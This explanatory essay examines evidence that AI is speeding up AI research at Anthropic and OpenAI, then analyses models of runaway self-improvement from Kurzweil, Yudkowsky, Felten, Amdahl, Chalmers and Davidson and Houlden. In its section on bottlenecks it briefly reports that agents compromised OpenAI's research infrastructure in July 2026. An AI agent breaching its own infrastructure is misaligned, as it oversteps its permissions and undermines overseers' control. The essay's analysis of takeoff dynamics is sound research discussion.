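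In May, METR (2026) used a survey, which it called a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. The survey has separate questions about increases in speed and in the value of people's work, because the two can differ a lot. For example, someone may use AI to make a chart in an hour that would have taken two days by hand, but that they would never have made without AI. The chart may have been worth very little despite the time saved. METR (2026) also found that a survey of Anthropic's staff, in the company's February 2026 risk report, was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and questions.

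### From more code to more research

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because line counts measure quantity and not quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure means for output per researcher. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new lines were as good and concise as the old ones, and applied several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. Every model implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

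A simple formula from economics shows how such a calculation can go:

output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of a researcher's time that goes into coding. If coding takes 40 percent of the time and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 8^0.4, or about 2.3. If coding takes only 20 percent, the factor is 1.5. If lower quality makes the eightfold increase in code worth only a fourfold one, the factor in the 40 percent case falls from 2.3 to 1.7. So the same increase in code could produce quite a wide range of gains in research.

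OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 percent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its staff produces as much as a full team without agents, the agents multiply output per person by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This estimate assumes that all staff are equally productive, and it relies on people's guesses about a hypothetical trade.

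Employees' direct estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the estimates came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort.

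In METR's 2025 trial, developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about one and a half. An error of that size would reduce 12 to 8, which is still very high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if even a factor of four applied to all work, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely for the AI of that time. Staff may well be giving honest estimates for the tasks where they use AI most, which are closer to measures of task speed than of output.

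### Has the pace itself increased?

METR published an estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic in November 2026. Over 11 weeks, it examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 of the company's staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

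A steady rise in Epoch's index represents exponential growth in the length of benchmark tasks that models can complete. Naam writes that every five points on the index have corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models complete with 80 percent success. At 14 points a year, that length doubles about every four months. If the index rises twice as fast, the length still grows exponentially but doubles about every two months.

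METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the acceleration, and its best guess was that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of it. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. A pace twice that of earlier years can therefore be less than twice what it would have been without AI, which is compatible with Anthropic's own risk report from August. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research.

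The 80 percent is the least certain part of the estimate. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which is easier than advancing the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training does not settle this, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and the smaller experiments that precede a training run. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025.

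Measurements of the pace also have weaknesses. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caveat that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, making the later one look faster. Much of the evidence comes from models that only Anthropic has. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once with Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate.

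Outsiders can't check most of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which is one reason to take the conclusion seriously anyway.

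OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. On its internal version of Epoch's index, the frontier models it tracks have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17 percent faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, but the two figures cover overlapping periods and come from different versions of the index, so the difference is weak evidence of any acceleration. The contrast with Anthropic lends some support to Naam's point about catching up.

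A company could get a better estimate by experiment. It could give two similar research teams the same number of people and chips, let one use its latest models and restrict the other to models from a year earlier, and compare how much each team improved a model after six months. The experiment would be expensive, since the company would be deliberately slowing the second team, and ideas might leak between the teams. But it would measure AI's contribution without anyone having to guess what would have happened otherwise.

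### What could hold the loop back

OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than its figures for coding and experiments. Its September report explains that as agents take over some tasks, the tasks they do worst will take up more of researchers' time and become bottlenecks. OpenAI also expects computing power to limit progress more as other obstacles shrink. Its researchers were running more experiments than ever in August, but its supply of chips had also grown a lot, so the agents can't account for the whole increase.

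METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the following 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

Safety measures can also slow the loop. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It brought the service back with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, an important kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Some of the computing power went to other models, so the restrictions slowed particular projects more than the company's research as a whole.

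### How this bears on the charge of circularity

The complaint about a missing first step no longer applies to the tool loop. AlphaEvolve shortened the training of the models it runs on, and coding agents now help to build their successors, using existing chips and models. Good's argument began with a machine that surpasses everyone at designing machines (T3), but this loop started with less capable systems that do part of the work while people supply most of the ideas. Because it didn't need brain scanners or nanobots, it doesn't show how the brain loop could start, which was Becker's complaint.

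Forecasters also have less need to assume their conclusion by predicting faster progress from a general law of acceleration. They can start with the measured change at Anthropic and argue about its causes. The strength of the feedback is still very uncertain, since the best estimate of the pace comes from a single company and ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

Even an exact figure for the past year would not settle T5. Suppose the pace doubled mainly because agents took over much of the coding. They can't take over the same coding again, so the next doubling would have to come from something else, such as better ideas or more learning from each experiment. OpenAI's researchers credited most of the central ideas behind their latest models to people, though Codex's part in GPT-6.2 Astra gives some reason to think agents could supply more. To see whether the feedback is getting stronger,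 researchers would need to measure at least one more such increase and how much AI contributed to it.

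## How strong must the feedback be for progress to run away?

For progress to run away, each improvement has to bring the next one sooner, even though researchers usually make the easiest improvements first. A company can double the pace of its research once without meeting this condition. A few simple models show how much feedback a runaway requires.

### Kurzweil's equations

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil included a small mathematical model of the computer industry. It has two quantities: V, the computing power that a given sum of money buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He makes two assumptions about them, where *a* and *b* are constants:

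V = a × W

yearly growth of W = b × V

The first equation means that twice the knowledge gives twice the computing power. The second means that twice the computing power makes knowledge grow twice as fast. Putting the first into the second gives:

yearly growth of W = a × b × W

Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to its size, like savings at compound interest, so its growth is exponential. If *a* and *b* are both 1, W starts at 1 and new knowledge arrives once a year, W doubles each year, to 2, 4, 8 and then 16.

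Slightly different assumptions would replace exponential growth with something very different. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to the square root of computing power, W would rise only with the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the last. If the rate were proportional to the square of computing power, W would become infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil calls his first assumption conservative because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. But the second matters just as much, since it implies that a given percentage gain in knowledge never becomes harder to make.

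The exponential improvement in computers is weak evidence for the model because the two equations leave out research effort. Chip makers increased that effort 18-fold to keep Moore's law going.

To explain why computing had grown faster than exponentially, Kurzweil added spending on computers to his model. He assumed that this spending grows exponentially and speeds up the growth of knowledge, W, in proportion. The growth rate of W then also rises exponentially, so W grows as a double exponential. (The solution he printed is wrong, because its growth rate rises only linearly.) In the curve he fitted to twentieth-century computers, the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to about 14 months in 2000. It keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and Kurzweil writes that growth rates "remain finite". The extra acceleration comes entirely from the spending, and the model doesn't explain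 why spending should keep growing.

### Doublings that take half as long each time

Yudkowsky (1996) described a loop that does reach infinity, in a mailing-list exchange with Hanson twelve years before their debate about UberTool. Hanson had objected that each improvement in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to make it, and that people knew far too little to rule this out.

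Yudkowsky replied with Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which every doubling takes the researchers two years of their own time but only half as much calendar time as the last. To find the total in calendar years, call it S:

S = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...

2S = 4 + 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... = 4 + S

So S is 4, and computing power becomes infinite after four years. Yudkowsky concluded that researchers on such computers could finish any task "no matter how it scales up".

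This doesn't answer Hanson, because if every doubling takes the researchers two years of their own time, the task isn't getting any harder, and Hanson questioned that assumption. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked an article containing the same series as obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

### The general condition

Hanson's objection can be turned into a rule. Suppose each doubling of a technology multiplies the speed of research by *s* and the amount of work needed for the next doubling by *d*. Then:

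time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d/s

Doubling times shrink only if each doubling raises research speed by more than it raises difficulty (*s* > *d*). In Yudkowsky's series, *s* is 2 and *d* is 1.

Now suppose that the first doubling takes two years, each doubling makes research twice as fast (s = 2), and each new doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last (d = 1.5). The second doubling needs three years of work at the original speed, which researchers now finish in a year and a half. The third needs four and a half years of work, which takes just over 13 months at four times the original speed. Each interval is three-quarters (d/s) as long as the one before, so all the intervals add up to the first divided by (1 − d/s), which is 2/0.25, or eight years. Growing difficulty delays the runaway from year 4 to year 8 but does not prevent it.

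If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the second needs six years of work at the original speed. Researchers who work twice as fast finish it in three years. The third takes four and a half years, and the intervals keep growing. The table shows when each doubling is complete if research speed doubles each time.

| Work for each new doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
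| The same as the last (d = 1) | year 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | just under 4 |
| 1.5 times the last | year 2 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Twice the last | year 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Three times the last | year 2 | 5 | 9.5 | 16.25 | 227 |

The third row is ordinary exponential growth, which requires difficulty and research speed to rise at exactly the same rate. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls asking Kurzweil why Moore's law should keep its usual pace once machines had a billion times the computing power of a brain. Kurzweil seemed to suggest, off the cuff, that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them. Yudkowsky asked why the two rates should match. The question matters because even a small mismatch would eventually make the doubling times much shorter or much longer.

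Yudkowsky argued that human engineers had doubled computing power at steady intervals without thinking any faster, so engineers running on the chips they designed should double it at ever shorter intervals. He left out the growth in the number of human engineers. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, each doubling of chip density took about 14 percent more research than the one before, so a workforce of fixed size would have needed about 14 percent longer each time.

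The conclusion still holds after this correction. If researchers worked twice as fast after every doubling, each doubling would take 1.14/2, or 0.57, times as long as the last. With a first doubling of two years, the runaway would come after about 4.7 years instead of four. The rising difficulty of chip research was enough to prevent a runaway with human designers, but it would not prevent one if every part of the work doubled in speed each time.

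### One gain or many

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky uses bonds to explain the difference between a single gain and a lasting feedback loop. If a man buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest, his income rises once and then stays level. If he had $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvested 80 percent of the interest, his savings would grow by 4 percent a year, and each year's gain would be larger than the last.

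Yudkowsky tests whether a feedback loop is strong by imagining a sudden gift and asking how much it speeds up growth. A gift of $10,000 makes no long-run difference to a man who always spends gifts. For a society of researchers running on computers, a gift of chips six doublings ahead of their own would make progress 64 times as fast in calendar time. Hanson objected in the comments that factors can reinforce one another in a loop without accelerating growth. Yudkowsky agreed that many loops stall, and that if the returns are poor enough, feeding them back leaves progress slower than before.

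The length of each round also matters. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. In Fermi's reactor, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the number grew. It doubled only every two minutes because the reaction could not sustain itself without the roughly 0.6 percent of neutrons that came from atoms that took a while to break down. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce the same 1.0006 average, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

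Yudkowsky warns that this is an illustration, not an argument that AI will behave like uranium. But the distinction also applies to technology. A company can use an improvement to its software within weeks, while a better chip design may have to wait for a new factory. Two loops with equal returns per round could therefore differ greatly in speed.

### Felten: exponential growth is not a singularity

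Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that a singularity requires more than exponential growth. Even a bank account at 1 percent interest grows exponentially. In a literal singularity, machine intelligence would have to grow faster than any exponential, and its doubling time would fall to zero. Felten knows of no theoretical reason to expect this, and writes that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially.

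A comment on the post, signed Paul Christiano, disputes the last claim. World population growth rose from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, 0.1 and then 1 percent, and most measures of human output show a similar pattern over the long run. Christiano accepts that growth rates can't rise forever, but he thinks the better question is whether they could still reach 10 or 100 percent a year, which most people would count as a singularity.

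Population is a good counterexample to Felten, and it also shows how such a loop can end. Its growth rate rose for thousands of years, peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s, and has since fallen below 1 percent, mainly because people chose to have fewer children.

Felten's second post for Princeton CITP, from January 2018, gives a reason to expect weak feedback. Computer chess programs improved by a roughly constant number of rating points a year for more than 30 years, even though computing power and algorithmic efficiency grew exponentially. If designing machines is like chess, a far more intelligent machine would be only slightly better at designing its successor. Felten calculates that intelligence would then grow like T × log(T), where T is time, barely faster than linear growth.

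The comparison depends heavily on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much, and one rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the ratio of expected scores. Neither the rating nor the ratio measures how much sooner the next improvement arrives, which is what a runaway depends on.

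Chess also provides evidence that better software can make up for less computing power. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, with Deep Rybka 3, a later program for ordinary computers. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher with roughly a fifth of the computing power. Felten could still be right about diminishing returns, though he acknowledges that nobody knows whether machine design resembles chess.

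### Amdahl's law

In the worked cases above, all the work speeds up together. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can use them. The same arithmetic applies to any project. If *u* is the share of the time that nobody can shorten, and the rest becomes *f* times as fast, then:

overall speedup = 1 / (u + (1 − u)/f)

If a job takes 100 days and 20 of them are a fixed wait, doing the other 80 days of work ten times as fast cuts the job to 28 days, an overall speedup of about 3.6. Doing that work a hundred times as fast cuts the job to 20.8 days. Even if the work took no time, the job would still take 20 days, so a project that spends a fifth of its time on a fixed wait can become at most five times as fast.

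An animal experiment can have a much larger fixed share. Suppose a study of ageing in mice takes a year, with four months for planning and analysis and eight months for the mice to grow older. A machine that did the planning and analysis instantly would cut the study to eight months, making it 1.5 times as fast. Amodei allows for such delays in his forecast for biology, which is one reason he expects a compressed century of progress to take years.

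Now suppose a new AI model takes ten months, six for research and programming and four for the training run. If agents do the research and programming ten times as fast, the total falls to 4.6 months. Even if that work were instant, training would still take four months, so the overall speedup can't exceed 2.5 times. But unlike a mouse's lifespan, a training run can get shorter. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for an equally good model, the same chips can train it in two months. Companies often use such savings to train a larger, better model in the same time instead.

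A fixed wait in every round rules out infinite speed, but it prevents a large acceleration only if it is long. Suppose each doubling in the worked case of growing difficulty and shrinking intervals includes three months that nobody can shorten. The intervals would then level off at three months, giving exponential growth with four doublings a year. The technology would become 16 times better every year.

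### Kelly and Anissimov on experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks the fixed share is large in most of science. In The Technium's *Thinkism*, he criticises the idea that intelligence alone solves problems, including a scenario in which a new AI works out within hours how proteins fold, orders some by post and has advanced nanotechnology a few days later. Kelly argues that no amount of thought about the existing literature will reveal how cells age, because scientists don't have the right data. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Researchers could speed up a simulation of a cell, but they would still have to test it against real cells, which have a slow metabolism.

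Kelly accepts that AI may greatly accelerate discovery, but he objects to the idea of an instant singularity. His Technium post makes a strong case against one, but its case against change over five or ten years is weaker because he doesn't estimate how much of a scientist's time is spent waiting.

Michael Anissimov, a writer who expects an intelligence explosion, replies in *Think Twice* (2013) that scientists could speed up experimental work by running experiments faster, using less material, running more of them at once and choosing better ones. He describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, and imagines warehouses full of such machines. He adds that a more intelligent scientist might learn from ten experiments what another would need a thousand to discover.

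Running more experiments at once produces more results but doesn't make any experiment finish sooner, so it helps little when each experiment depends on the last. Choosing experiments better is more promising, because it could make some steps unnecessary. *Think Twice* supports this with inventions that people could have made much earlier, such as the hot-air balloon, which the Romans had the materials to build. Anissimov chose these examples in hindsight, so they show that people miss opportunities but not how many a machine would find.

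The protein problem in Kelly's scenario has since provided a partial test. By 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most proteins from their sequences. This supports Kelly in that AlphaFold had to learn from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had measured over half a century, but it also supports Anissimov, because researchers can now get a useful prediction in minutes where a laboratory might once have needed months. Advanced nanotechnology did not follow within days, but AlphaFold is not the general intelligence assumed in the scenario.

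Kelly's objection applies least to AI research. Most experiments in that field are computations, so better software can speed up the experiments as well as the thinking. The bottlenecks are chips, electricity and the time a training run takes.

### Do smarter machines design proportionately better ones?

The conditions so far concern time. Good's argument also requires that each machine can design a better one (T4), however long that takes. Chalmers identifies the crucial assumption as the "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

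Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can design one at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 generations the latest machine would be more than 100 times as intelligent as a person, since 1.1^49 is about 107. Chalmers contrasts this with diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on. Machines would then keep improving but never become more than about 21 percent more intelligent than people.

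The thesis covers what a machine can design but not how long the design takes. If each of the 49 generations took twice as long as the one before, machines would never reach the last of them in practice. Chalmers therefore argues separately that machines more intelligent than people will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality comes from people. Alan Turing and an average person differ little in ability on the scale of all possible minds, but Turing designed a computer and most people never do. Chalmers infers that a 10 percent gain in intelligence might lead to gains of more than 10 percent in the next generation. The example suggests that small differences in ability can matter a lot, but it covers only one point on the scale. Turing could also draw on the work of other mathematicians and engineers, so his intelligence doesn't account for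 the whole difference.

In a later reply to critics, Chalmers repeats an objection from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A superteacher is someone taught to be a better teacher than anyone alive. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". This parody has the same form as Good's argument, but hardly anyone would believe its conclusion. A teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and human brains limit what any pupil can learn. Chalmers thinks that AI design may differ from teaching in both respects, but finding out whether it does takes evidence as well as Good's reasoning.

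The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that ever smaller gains could approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument defines each new generation as better by at least a fixed amount. This answers the logical objection but leaves open whether machines can keep making gains of that size. Chalmers wrote that he had no knockdown argument, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on the proportionality thesis.

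The philosopher David Thorstad has since argued that sustained growth of this kind is unlikely, and that people who predict it need very strong evidence. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find, as they did in chip design. This makes *d* greater than 1, but a runaway fails only if *d* is at least as large as *s*. Judging by the chip figures, difficulty can grow much more slowly than that, though AI research may be different.

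Thorstad also points to bottlenecks and physical limits. By Amdahl's law, a single slow step can hold back the whole process, which seems to be his strongest objection to a sudden explosion. The physical limits are probably further off. Yudkowsky notes that signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and calculates that physics allows thinking at least a million times as fast as a human's. At that speed, a year of thought takes 31 seconds. The calculation doesn't show how quickly engineers could approach that speed.

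Thorstad also argues, much as Felten does about chess, that exponentially more computing power has brought only steady gains in performance in several fields, including Go and weather forecasting. This is good evidence against an explosion that depends on hardware alone, but weaker evidence against one that also includes better algorithms. The result again depends on the scale used to measure performance.

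Chalmers can also fall back on a weaker claim. His argument only needs the proportionality thesis to hold for one type of AI, over enough generations to get far beyond human ability. This version is harder to refute, since evidence of eventual limits no longer counts against it, but it requires evidence about the particular machines that engineers are building.

### Estimates for AI research

Economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate the balance between speed and difficulty for AI software. They often use *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Efficiency means how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power.

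Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling software efficiency doubles the research they can do on the same chips, so *s* is 2. If *r* is 1, each doubling takes about twice as much research as the last, so *d* is also 2 and progress is exponential. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, including Ege Erdil, estimated *r* for several kinds of software. Their estimate was above 1 for computer vision and below 1 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the arrival of advanced AI, used such evidence to forecast what would happen once AI systems could do all AI research. Their central estimate of *r* was 1.2, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table restates these values in terms of the general condition.

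| Value of r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times as much | 2.8 times as long |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times as much | 0.89 times as long |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times as much | 0.61 times as long |

At the central estimate, software would have to become 64 times as efficient before the doubling time halved. The range includes both a quick runaway and a rapid slowdown. Davidson and Houlden also allowed for an initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and for returns that fall as software nears its limits. They estimated a chance of about 60 percent that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20 percent that more than ten years would.

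These forecasts apply only once AI does all AI research, and today's agents are still far from that. The estimates of *r* are also uncertain. Researchers have to infer the total effort behind a piece of software from proxies such as the number of people in a field, and past research used growing amounts of computing power as well as more people. If much of the progress came from larger experiments, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than expected from *r*.

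Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined that problem in 2025 with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated how easily a company can replace computing power for experiments with more research labour. In their basic model the two replace each other easily, so a shortage of chips would not prevent a runaway. Experiments on the largest models need more computing power as those models grow, and when Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, they found almost no substitution, which would make chips a severe bottleneck. Which result applies depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

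A company could help settle this by having researchers try to improve large models using only small experiments, then checking how many of the improvements still work at full scale. If most did, AI researchers could make rapid progress on a fixed supply of chips. If few did, the pace would depend on how quickly companies could build data centres.

Forecasters who know this evidence well still disagree. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.
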